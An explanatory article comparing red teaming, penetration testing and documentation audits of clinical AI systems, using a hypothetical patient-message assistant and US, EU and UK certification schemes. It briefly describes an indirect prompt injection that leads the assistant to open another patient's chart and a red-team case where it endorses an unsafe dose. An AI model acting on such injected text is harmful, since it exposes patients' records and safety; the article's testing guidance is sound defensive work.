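# Red teaming and penetration testing of clinical AI systems, and how they differ from documentation audits

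## What clinical AI systems are and three ways of checking them

A clinical AI system is an AI model together with the software, data sources, connected tools and human review through which it affects a patient's care. Hospitals, developers and regulators can check one by auditing its documentation, by measuring its performance on ordinary cases, or by deliberately trying to make it fail, which is called adversarial testing. Adversarial testing has two main forms. In red teaming, testers try to make the AI behave unsafely, produce false or biased output, or breach privacy. In penetration testing, they try, with permission and within an agreed scope, to break into the system or misuse it.

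The definition includes more than the model because a model's mistake reaches a patient only through the other parts of the system. A wrong dose in a draft harms nobody if a nurse deletes it, but the same dose might harm a patient if it is one of forty requests that a tired doctor clears at the end of the day.

### The main kinds

Image readers, which mark suspected findings on a scan or move an urgent scan up the list, dominate the regulated part of the field. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, including 331 that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025, down from 85.5% in the previous three years. As the paper notes, these figures count authorisations, not use. The specialty label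 also does not reliably show who acts on the output, since emergency doctors or neurologists may respond to a triage tool that the regulator files under radiology.

Risk scores estimate the chance of an event, such as a stroke or a return to hospital, from data in the record. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, is building a more ambitious version called Curiosity, which generates a patient's likely course of care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), Yale researchers tested it on 3,000 patients who had left the emergency department after abdominal pain. It predicted hospital admission after a return visit better than a conventional model did, but the researchers' article had not yet been peer reviewed.

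Chatbots answer patients directly, usually without a clinician involved. Some are general products that people also ask about their health. Others can draw on a patient's own medical records. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) describes two of these, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and an assistant from Amazon One Medical. Epic's equivalent, Ask Emmie, is part of the portal where patients read their test results.

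Decision support gives clinicians answers or suggestions and leaves the action to them. For example, case managers at Sentara Health, a 12-hospital system in Virginia and North Carolina, use a tool that answers plain-language questions by searching the patient's chart, including records from outside Sentara. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* reports that each answer has citations that open the underlying data, so sceptical users can check it.

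Note-writing tools record a visit and draft the clinician's note. Epic describes its AI Charting as also queuing up orders based on the conversation, which brings it closer to the last kind of system, agents, which carry out tasks in the health record or other software. Epic's Agent Factory, now with early adopters and due for wide release in 2027, lets a hospital build agents without writing code, and in October 2026 the company added a way for them to work in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Each added tool increases the share of possible failures that result in an action rather than just faulty text.

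### An example: the message assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that reads the record, drafts replies to patients' messages and can queue refill requests for approval. Most of this already exists. Clinicians at BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine in St. Louis receive more than 5 million portal messages a year. They use an Epic tool, ART, that reads the patient's message and relevant parts of the record, then drafts a reply. WashU IT says a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards every draft before anything is sent. Only the refill queue is hypothetical, and it would be a small addition given what note-writing tools now do with orders.

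The assistant has at least seven parts, each of which can fail:

| Part | What it does | One possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's message | Starts the task | The patient asks for a dose that nobody prescribed |
| Health record | Supplies medicines, allergies and notes | A note from another hospital lists a drug that the patient stopped last year |
| Retrieval software | Selects what the model receives from the record | It leaves out the latest kidney test |
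| Language model | Writes the draft | It gives false reassurance that two drugs are safe together |
| Refill tool | Places a request in the queue | It accepts the wrong strength |
| Access controls | Limit which records the assistant can open | They allow it into another patient's chart |
| Clinician review | Approves, edits or discards | The clinician approves without looking at the record |

Prescription refills are a useful test case because they look like clerical work. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports a survey of 1,185 patients in which 57.4% preferred a faster AI reply for logistical matters, which included refills, while 63.1% would wait for a clinician when the question was medical. But a refill becomes a medical question if the patient's kidneys have worsened since the last prescription, and the patient and the assistant may both fail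 to notice.

### What each check asks

An auditor checks whether the required process and records exist. For the message assistant, that means reading the policy that a clinician must approve every draft, the list of staff with access, the vendor's account of its own testing and perhaps the log of approvals. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) manual for security assessors, calls this kind of work examination. According to the guide, documents set out how a system is meant to work, some of that information is available nowhere else, and reading them barely disturbs the system. But if the log shows that clinicians approved every draft, an auditor can't tell from it whether they reviewed good drafts carefully or had stopped reading them.

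Performance evaluation measures accuracy or outcomes on ordinary cases. One example is OpenAI's evaluation of a tool that lets clinicians query Epic records through ChatGPT. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports that physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses and rated 99.1% of the responses as safe. If the company's own figures are accurate, about 39 ratings were something other than "safe". A hospital would want to know what those had in common and whether a slightly different question would have produced many more, which an average over ordinary cases cannot show.

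Other evaluations measure how these tools affect clinicians' work. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reported that researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center linked use of ART's drafts to a 29.5% shorter turnaround, but that overall response times rose by 8.6% after the tool was introduced, partly because clinicians must review each draft. The result concerns time, not missed errors, but it suggests that the review step, on which the safety case for such assistants largely rests, adds to clinicians' work.

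Adversarial testers try to find out what makes the system fail and what happens when it does. A tester might put a wrong drug into a fictitious patient's record, send a refill request, and follow it to the end to see whether the draft repeats the error, whether the request enters the queue, and whether the clinician stops it. The later steps matter as much as the first, because a model that errs fairly often but whose output is reliably checked may do less harm than a better model whose output isn't checked.

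Scarfone and colleagues define testing as exercising a system under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. This covers both performance evaluation and adversarial testing, which differ in how people choose the conditions. Evaluators sample conditions that are typical of normal use, while adversarial testers look for conditions that make the system fail. The two failure rates are therefore not comparable. If 30% of attack attempts succeed, the share of patients at risk is still unknown.

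Attacking a system does not make reviewing its documentation redundant. According to the NIST guide, testing gives a more accurate picture of security than examination, but it can disrupt live systems, is usually narrow in scope because time is limited, and is less likely to expose weaknesses in policy and configuration. The guide recommends combining the two. It dates from 2008 and was written for computer networks, but the reasoning also applies to hospitals, where a failed test could cause a real patient to receive the wrong tablets.

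### Red teaming and penetration testing

Red teamers test how the AI behaves. With a language model, they mostly write questions and messages, and they need to know enough medicine to recognise when a fluent, courteous answer would hurt someone. They typically report a type of bad answer and the circumstances that produce it, for instance that the assistant endorses an unsafe dose once the patient claims a doctor has already agreed to it.

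A penetration tester attacks the software, accounts, network and devices around the model, and needs a security engineer's skills. NIST's page of definitions, *penetration testing*, describes assessors who work under set constraints and try to get past a system's security features, often by combining several weaknesses to gain more access than any one would give. The typical finding is a security flaw, such as a login that lets one patient open another's messages.

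Penetration testing and red teaming also differ in how their findings can be repaired. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, which a small code change often fixes, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. The paper allows for exceptions such as Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors that also resists any general patch. A hospital can often fix a problem found by a penetration tester and retest it. After a red-team finding, it will more likely be able only to reduce how often the failure occurs, and other parts of the system will have to contain the remaining failures.

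Red teaming and penetration testing both came to AI from other fields. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red team to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century Prussian tabletop war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and then to Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, where red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in a 1997 exercise it played the attacker against the Defense Department. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to date.

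The terms are still not settled. In computer security, a red team imitates a particular adversary, while penetration testers search for vulnerabilities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) keeps this older distinction, but AI developers have often narrowed "red teaming" to mean prompting a language model. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that this leaves out other AI systems, which in medicine would mean most image readers and many risk scores. Testers can attack an image reader too, by altering the image. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the relation between red teaming and penetration testing as still "being discovered". A hospital whose vendor says it has "red-teamed" a product should therefore ask which parts the testers attacked.

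Red teaming and penetration testing overlap most clearly in prompt injection, where someone places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document, record or web page. Suppose such text in a message leads the assistant to fetch a second patient's chart. A red teamer would report that the model followed the instruction, while a penetration tester would report that the assistant's account could open the second chart. Both findings are correct, and the access problem is probably easier to fix permanently.

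Sinha and colleagues want joint teams for this reason, drawing on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for or exploiting conventional software flaws. Papers are an imperfect record of practice, so the real gap may be smaller. Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For the message assistant, the case for joint testing looks stronger, because a model and a refill tool that are acceptable on their own can still produce a wrong prescription together.

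### Failures without an attacker

Some of the failures in the assistant's table can happen without malice. For example, a patient might misremember a phone call and ask for a refill at a dose that nobody prescribed, or a clerk might file a note under the wrong name. Such cases should not be left out of a test merely because the word "adversarial" may not fit them. CSET reports that some experts already consider prompting closer to stress testing than to traditional red teaming.

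The assistant receives the same wrong note whether a clerk misfiled it or an intruder planted it, and the patient gets the same wrong tablets. Honest errors are likely to be much more common than planted ones. If one message in 10,000 contained a medically important false premise (an invented rate, for illustration), a system with 5 million messages a year would receive 500 of them. A performance evaluation using 4,363 ordinary messages would include, on average, fewer than one, so testers have to write such cases deliberately.

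The record is just as exposed, because Epic's summaries include notes from other organisations. According to Fierce Healthcare, 68% of the users Epic surveyed said that these summaries had shown them patient information they would not otherwise have found. This is a real benefit, but another hospital's mistake can enter a draft in the same way and look like new, useful information.

People who work on patient safety already count failures of this sort. TechTarget reported that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first in its 2026 list of health technology hazards, out of concern about false or misleading answers to people seeking help. *Evaluating the safety of large language models in healthcare and dentistry* (Umer, Shaikh and Ur Rahman, 2026) likewise lists both adversarial and misleading inputs as triggers of unpredictable behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues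 go further and make failure "under real-world conditions" the central question of red teaming, whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

Malicious cases still need separate treatment because attackers adapt. After a hospital installs a filter, a person who wants opioids or someone else's records may try again with different wording, whereas honest errors such as misfiled notes do not change in response. For honest errors, testers need to estimate how often each one occurs in ordinary use. For attacks, they need a threat model, which is a description of who might cause the failure, with what access, by what route and with what harm. Testers should report the two separately because a combined pass rate would be hard to interpret.

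## What a documentation audit examines and what it can establish

Most of the checks a clinical AI vendor goes through before a hospital signs a contract are documentation audits. The standards behind these audits differ considerably in the testing they require, but the audits follow much the same steps.

### An audit from start to finish

In late July 2026, Joint Commission, the independent body that accredits most American health systems, certified Hackensack Meridian Health's use of AI. Hackensack Meridian, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, was the first US health system to receive this certification. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* describes the review.

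The chosen standard determines most of what the auditor examines. Joint Commission (2026) lists five areas for its certification: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring of safety and performance, and transparency and training. The certificate covers the organisation and "does not validate or certify individual AI products or tools". A hospital could therefore hold it while using a poor note-writing tool, provided it had a sound process for detecting the tool's faults.

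Next, the organisation gathers its evidence. Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification* describes this stage from the perspective of BENZAIT, a consultancy with a service to sell, which prepared the first certified system for its review. BENZAIT brought the existing procedures into line with the standards and assembled evidence for each one. The additions included rules on what to tell patients about AI, training requirements for staff and the board, and separate reviews for generative AI and for agents. Nothing in this account is improper, since certification is largely meant to get hospitals to write missing procedures. However, the auditor works from evidence that the audited organisation has selected and tidied, and some of the procedures may be only weeks old.

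Auditors then conduct interviews. Joint Commission told Hackensack Meridian which people it wanted to speak to and which tools on the inventory it needed to assess, and its surveyor examined how the health system scored each tool for risk. Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, suggests rating clinicians' concerns from zero (none) to three (serious) and adding up the ratings. A surveyor can check that the scores exist and that high-scoring tools get closer monitoring. The surveyor does not test the tools, so the audit cannot establish whether a tool that scores four is safer than one that scores nine.

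Auditors also rarely look at everything. Under Joint Commission's guide to its separate certification for health data, reviewers of a large system assess a sample of its hospitals when each one runs its own data activities. Small samples often miss rare failures. Suppose 2% of the replies that the message assistant drafted went out without a clinician's approval. An auditor who checked 25 replies would have about a 60% chance (0.98 to the power of 25) of finding that all were approved. The auditor would need to check 149 replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that wasn't.

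Finally, the auditor lists gaps in the evidence, and the organisation corrects or explains them. The result is a certificate or report that names the organisation, the scope and the date. Hackensack Meridian received its certificate within three weeks, although BENZAIT's founder says the framework behind it had been in use for four years. In the other schemes a vendor is likely to meet, certificates last between one and five years, which is long enough to replace the model several times.

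### What the schemes require by way of testing

Most of these schemes do not require anyone to attack a product before it is certified, so a buyer cannot conclude from the certificate alone that anyone did.

The HIPAA Security Rule, the US regulation on safeguards for electronic patient data, requires hospitals and the vendors that handle such data for them to analyse the risks to the data and periodically evaluate their safeguards. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *The HIPAA Security Rule Is About to Change* notes that the rule has never explicitly required penetration testing.

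The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to change this in January 2025. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* lists the main duties: a penetration test and a compliance audit at least every 12 months, a vulnerability scan (an automated search for known flaws) at least every six months, and yearly written verification that vendors have certain technical safeguards in place. Many hospitals objected to the cost. In December 2025, more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked HHS to drop the proposal, according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office responsible for HIPAA, later said the office was still reviewing 4,700 comments and had not decided which parts, if any, to finalise.

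HHS has since moved its target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and the proposal's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports. These dates do not bind HHS. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* (2026) says that a long-term listing generally means the department expects no final rule within 12 months. The HIPAA rule that HHS finished in November 2026 amends only the Privacy Rule, as National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) explains, though some people have described it as a security update. So in late 2026 HIPAA still requires a risk analysis but not a penetration test. Even the proposed test would cover only systems that handle patient data, and a tester could complete it without asking the model any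 medical questions.

Hospitals often ask vendors for a SOC 2 report as well. In it, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, on its controls for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also samples records from a period, commonly three to twelve months, to see whether the controls worked. The criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants mention penetration testing as one way to evaluate controls but do not require it. Many vendors commission a test anyway and give the report to the auditor, who checks that it is recent and that the vendor dealt with its findings.

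HITRUST, a private US certification scheme that began in healthcare, is stricter. Its main certificates last one or two years, depending on the level. Its optional AI security certification requires assessments, such as red teaming or penetration testing, that consider AI-specific threats. These must be run before deployment and at least yearly afterwards. No other US scheme covered here comes as close to requiring an adversarial test of the model. However, the vendor or its contractor runs the test, and HITRUST's assessors review the evidence. The tests also focus on security threats, so they may not reveal bad medical advice given to an honest patient.

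ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, define how it verifies and validates its systems, and keep records of this work, but the organisation chooses the methods. An adversarial test would count, and an ordinary accuracy study might too. Certificates last three years, with surveillance audits each year.

Joint Commission's certificate grew out of guidance that it wrote in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body. The data security part of that guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, recommends encryption, access controls, an incident plan, and regular security assessments and vulnerability scans. That part doesn't mention penetration testing or red teaming. The guidance also recommends that hospitals buying a tool ask the vendor how it tested and validated the tool, how it evaluated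 bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that represents local conditions. A vendor can answer most of these questions in writing. CHAI has since published more detailed playbooks, which Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* describes as the framework for achieving the certificate. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the playbooks' subjects include risk assessment and vendor oversight.

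In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission's leaders say they deliberately avoided making the standards too prescriptive so that both small rural clinics and major health systems could use them. This is a reasonable choice, since a compulsory red-team exercise would probably prevent most rural clinics from getting certified. But it also means that the certificate doesn't show whether anyone has attacked the tools that a hospital uses.

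In the European Union, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device that needs a certificate from a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires the manufacturer to verify and validate its software, including its security, and to put the results in a technical file. The manufacturer usually designs the tests and writes the reports itself. The notified body reviews the documentation, audits the manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and can ask for further tests. A certificate lasts up to five years.

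The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would add a more specific requirement that high-risk systems be resilient against attempts to manipulate them, for example through poisoned training data or inputs designed to make the model err. A notified body that isn't satisfied with the manufacturer's tests must, where appropriate, carry out its own. These duties do not apply to medical devices yet, so a device certificate issued today is not evidence that the product meets them.

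The clearest demand for an attack comes from the UK. Buyers in the National Health Service (NHS) use a form called the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, introduced in 2021, to ask vendors for a summary of an external penetration test from the previous 12 months. They also ask for a clinical safety case and a hazard log, both supervised by a named clinical safety officer. The penetration test must cover a standard list of ten common types of flaw in web applications. A tester could cover the whole list by testing the message assistant's login page and servers, without trying to mislead the language model.

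When a scheme accepts a test report, the auditor treats it as another document. Suppose a tester attacks the message assistant in March, the vendor replaces its language model in June, and the auditor reads the report in November. The auditor can correctly record that a qualified firm tested the product within the past year and that the vendor fixed the problems the firm found, but the hospital is now using a model that nobody has attacked. An auditor could catch this in a few minutes by comparing the version number in the report with the one in use, yet surprisingly few of these schemes depend on that comparison.

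### The end of the US model card rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the US certification scheme for health-record software. Under a rule that ONC finalised in late 2023, the scheme used to require developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, describing how they had built, validated and maintained it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Together they made up a model card, a short standard document stating a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists intended use, known risks, training data and external validation among the contents.

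ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* states that the duty covered tools made by other companies if the record supplier offered them as part of its certified product. For simpler tools built on published research or guidelines, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required items such as a citation and the developer's name. These requirements did not test the tools. A developer whose model had no external validation could comply by stating that the information was unavailable. A hospital would at least have learned from this that nobody had checked the model elsewhere.

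ONC proposed in December 2025 to "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to the agency about the plan and compared the card to a nutrition label. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion and the 13 privacy and security criteria that the agency also planned to drop, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes the model card requirements but keeps the privacy and security criteria. In all, it removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed.

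According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, developers no longer have to support the source attributes, give users access to them or carry out the risk management that the 2023 rule required for predictive tools. The final rule also removes some test evidence. Developers used to run usability tests to show that their design was safe, but now they only attest that it is. They no longer submit plans for testing their products in real use, and they report results only for certain software interfaces.

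ONC bases its argument on developers' reports that most clinicians did not use the cards. This is plausible, since a doctor with a full clinic is unlikely to open a list of 31 attributes. But the more important reader was probably the committee deciding whether to buy the tool, and low use by clinicians is weak evidence of how useful the cards were to that committee. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet the tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, possibly in one it could propose before the end of 2026.

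In the meantime, hospitals will have to get the information through their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their licence and service agreements for this reason. It also notes that ONC expects developers to spend their savings on innovation rather than lower prices. An 18-hospital system can probably make a model card a condition of purchase. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to vet a product that lacks a model card.

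### What only an audit can establish

The best argument for auditing documents is that some important facts about a clinical AI system never show up in its behaviour. A tester could attack the message assistant for a month without learning where its training data came from, or whether the vendor is using one hospital's messages to improve a product it sells to others. Klein says Hackensack Meridian's contracts forbid vendors from using its patients' data for their own benefit unless they show that sharing it would improve patient care. An auditor can read the contract and ask for the vendor's records of what it did with the data.

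A documentation audit can also examine accountability. A red team might show that the assistant endorses an unsafe dose, but the hospital also needs someone who has the authority to switch it off, even on a Sunday night, and who knows that the decision is theirs. Auditors check this by reading the policy and then asking the person it names.

Audits also help keep adversarial tests current. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend clear channels between vendors and the people who monitor a tool, so that hospitals hear about updates that might call for an unplanned check. If a vendor changes the model without telling anyone, even an excellent test stops being informative, and nobody knows it. An auditor can find unannounced changes by comparing the vendor's release history with the hospital's change log, without running any tests.

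Incident records also provide evidence of failures in ordinary care, which attackers can't supply. The guidance asks hospitals to record near misses and harm involving AI in their existing incident systems and to share them confidentially with an independent organisation. An auditor can trace five reports from nurses about wrong drafts to see who read each one, whether it reached the vendor and what changed. If all five ended up in the same inbox and nobody read them, the hospital has a serious problem regardless of what its red team found.

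Audits are also fairly easy to repeat. Joint Commission reviewed an 18-hospital system in three weeks, and much of the evidence should carry over to the next review. Adversarial testing of every AI tool in those hospitals would take far longer and require doctors and security engineers.

There is less evidence on whether certified organisations are safer. HITRUST reported that 99.41% of the environments it had certified did not report a breach in 2024. This figure is encouraging, but it comes from the organisation that sells the certificates, and there is no comparison group. Organisations that pay for a demanding certificate were probably already more careful than others.

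### When the documents and the product diverge

The value of an audit depends on the quality of the documents, and studies of clinical AI documentation have found large gaps. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu et al., 2022) checked the documentation of 12 widely used Epic models against 220 items drawn from 15 published guidelines on what developers should report about a model. The median model's documents covered 39% of the items that applied to it. Some of the shortfall arises because the guidelines differ on what matters, so no vendor could be expected to reach 100%.

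European certification does not guarantee good public documentation either. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) scored the publicly available information on 14 certified AI products for radiology. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible total, with a median of 29.1%. Hospitals can therefore check little about these products for themselves. The low scores do not show that the certification reviews were poor, because notified bodies see confidential files that the researchers did not.

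Readers can see when a document leaves information out, but they are less likely to notice when it states a figure that doesn't hold in their own hospital. The best-known case concerns an earlier version of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic's documentation gave values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

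At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the study did not reflect the tuning hospitals do before using the model, and it has since revised the model. Epic's original figures may also have been accurate for the hospitals and the definition of sepsis behind them. But an auditor in Michigan who correctly confirmed that Epic had documented its validation would have learned very little about the model's performance there. A performance evaluation on local patients, with no attacker involved, showed how that performance differed from Epic's figures.

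In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over claims about the accuracy of its software, which summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the claim was true. The company agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any such measure.

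A careful auditor could have questioned the figure without running the software. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company must check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take experts 25,000 hours. In a documentation audit, the auditor can ask how many summaries the vendor checked and who checked them, and a vendor with good evidence could answer in a sentence.

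The False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for US government money, has become another route. In 2025 Illumina, a maker of genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about the cybersecurity of its products. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* describes a whistleblower's claim that the company had ignored vulnerabilities, and that this led to misrepresentations in federal grants and contracts. The case relied on the Food and Drug Administration's older rules for manufacturers' quality systems rather than the device cybersecurity law of 2022, which lets the agency refuse to authorise a device on security grounds alone. The settlement is not a finding of liability, and the products were not clinical AI systems, but the same reasoning would apply to a vendor that knowingly certified an insecure AI device as secure.

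An older case shows that even a compulsory test may not establish what a product can do. eClinicalWorks, a supplier of health-record software, paid $155 million in 2017 to settle allegations that it had falsely obtained federal certification. Certified software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a full database. The government alleged that the company had instead typed the 16 codes needed for the certification test directly into its program. This case was also settled without a court finding. If the allegation was right, the product passed without the required capability because the company knew the test questions in advance. Adversarial testers can reduce this risk by choosing inputs that the vendor hasn't seen.

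In the Pieces and Illumina cases, investigators had written statements to compare with the products. This benefit of documentation is underrated. It is also a reason to regret the loss of the model card, because a vendor that puts little in writing makes fewer claims that anyone can prove false.

### Audit and adversarial test compared

The periods in the last row are typical ones, and a major update can make either kind of result obsolete overnight.

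| | Documentation audit | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The organisation, its processes and its records | The working system or a realistic copy |
| Input | Policies, contracts, logs, earlier test reports and interviews | Misleading or hostile messages, records and images, and attempts to break in |
| Question | Does the required process exist, and did people follow it in the sampled cases? | What makes the system fail, and does anything stop the failure before it reaches a patient? |
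| Output | A certificate, or a report listing gaps | Specific failures, the conditions that produce them and how often attempts succeed |
| Typical blind spot | Behaviour that nobody recorded, and claims that don't hold locally | Data provenance, responsibility, and attacks that nobody tried |
| How soon it goes out of date | Formally after one to five years, but sooner if staff, suppliers or procedures change | When the model, its instructions or its connected tools change, which may be within weeks |

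## Penetration testing of the software, device and network around the model

A vendor that gives an auditor a penetration test report has shown that someone tried to break in. How much a hospital can learn from the report depends on what the vendor let the testers attack, how long they had, and what the vendor did about the weaknesses they found.

### The stages of a test

The 2008 NIST guide divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers of a medical product also have to work out how each weakness could harm a patient.

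The vendor or hospital first agrees with the testers on a scope, which lists the parts the testers may attack. For the message assistant, a narrow scope would be the patient portal's login page and the servers behind it. A wider scope would add the retrieval software, the refill tool, the accounts they use and the connection to the company running the language model. The narrow test is cheaper and will probably produce fewer findings, so a vendor that mainly wants a report to show customers has little reason to pay for the wider one.

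The rules of engagement come next. They specify the dates and hours of the test, which methods are off limits, whom to call if something breaks, and how testers should handle any patient data they find. Other companies may have to agree to them too. Manufacturers may find it hard to test cloud services that third parties manage, according to *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026), a paper that the non-profit MITRE produced for the US government. The message assistant could easily depend on three outside companies (for the health record, the cloud servers and the model), and each could refuse to let testers attack its part.

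Whoever commissions the test also has to decide how much access to give the testers. The University of Minnesota's *The Center for Medical Device Cybersecurity and its Members Uncover Industry Needs*, an account of a meeting of device makers, care providers and insurers, distinguishes white-box, grey-box and black-box tests. White-box testers see the source code and designs, black-box testers start with only what an outsider could find, and grey-box testers get something in between, such as an ordinary user's login. Black-box tests can be less realistic than they sound, because a real attacker can spend months learning what the vendor could tell the testers in an hour, and some people with a motive to attack already have logins. I expect most hospitals would learn more from a two-week test of the message assistant if the testers started with a patient's account and a nurse's account.

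The testers then map the system by listing the servers, accounts and connections they can reach and comparing them with the vendor's diagram. In the message assistant, they would want to know which account the retrieval software uses to open charts. If it uses a single account with access to every patient's chart, a mistake elsewhere becomes much more serious.

A vulnerability scan only lists possible weaknesses, whereas penetration testers try to exploit them, often in combination. Suppose the portal reveals the internal number of another patient's record, and the retrieval software opens any record whose number it receives. The first flaw does little harm by itself, and the second does little harm as long as outsiders can't send the software a record number. But a patient who can get the number and send it to the software can read a stranger's chart. The testers should prove this with one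 fictitious record and go no further.

Security firms commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easily someone could exploit them and how much that would affect data and services. The score can be misleading in a hospital. A flaw that exposes 10,000 names and addresses may score higher than one that lets an outsider change a single entry in an allergy list, though the second is more likely to kill someone. MITRE has written a rubric for applying the system to medical devices, but a pharmacist or doctor should still help with the ratings, because using it requires knowing what a missing allergy entry can do to a patient.

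The testers' report describes each weakness, the evidence for it, its severity and a suggested repair. The vendor then repairs what it can, and the testers retest the product. A hospital should ask for the retest results, because the original report describes the product before any repairs.

### What the FDA recommends and what the law requires

The main US recommendations on testing medical devices are in the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 3 February to replace a version from June 2025. It tells manufacturers what security evidence to include when they apply to sell a device. The FDA recommends four categories of testing, among others:

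| Category | Evidence from the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Security requirements | Proof that it built each requirement into the design, and reasons for where it drew the system's boundary |
| Threat mitigation | Tests showing that the protections work against the threats in its own threat model |
| Vulnerability testing | Tests with misuse, malformed and unexpected inputs; fuzz testing, which feeds the software large amounts of random or damaged data; attempts to chain weaknesses together; scans for known flaws; and code analysis, including a search for built-in passwords |
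| Penetration testing | Attempts to discover and exploit weaknesses in the product |

The threat-mitigation tests depend heavily on the threat model. If the manufacturer never considered that someone might alter a scan before it reached the image reader, it would have no reason to test for that. Penetration testers can sometimes catch such gaps because they look for weaknesses the manufacturer didn't think of.

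The FDA wants a penetration test report to state the testers' independence and technical expertise, the scope, the duration, the methods, and the results, findings and observations. A reader can judge a test fairly well from the first four items, before reading the results. For instance, "no critical findings" means little if the testers were two of the product's developers who spent three days on its login page.

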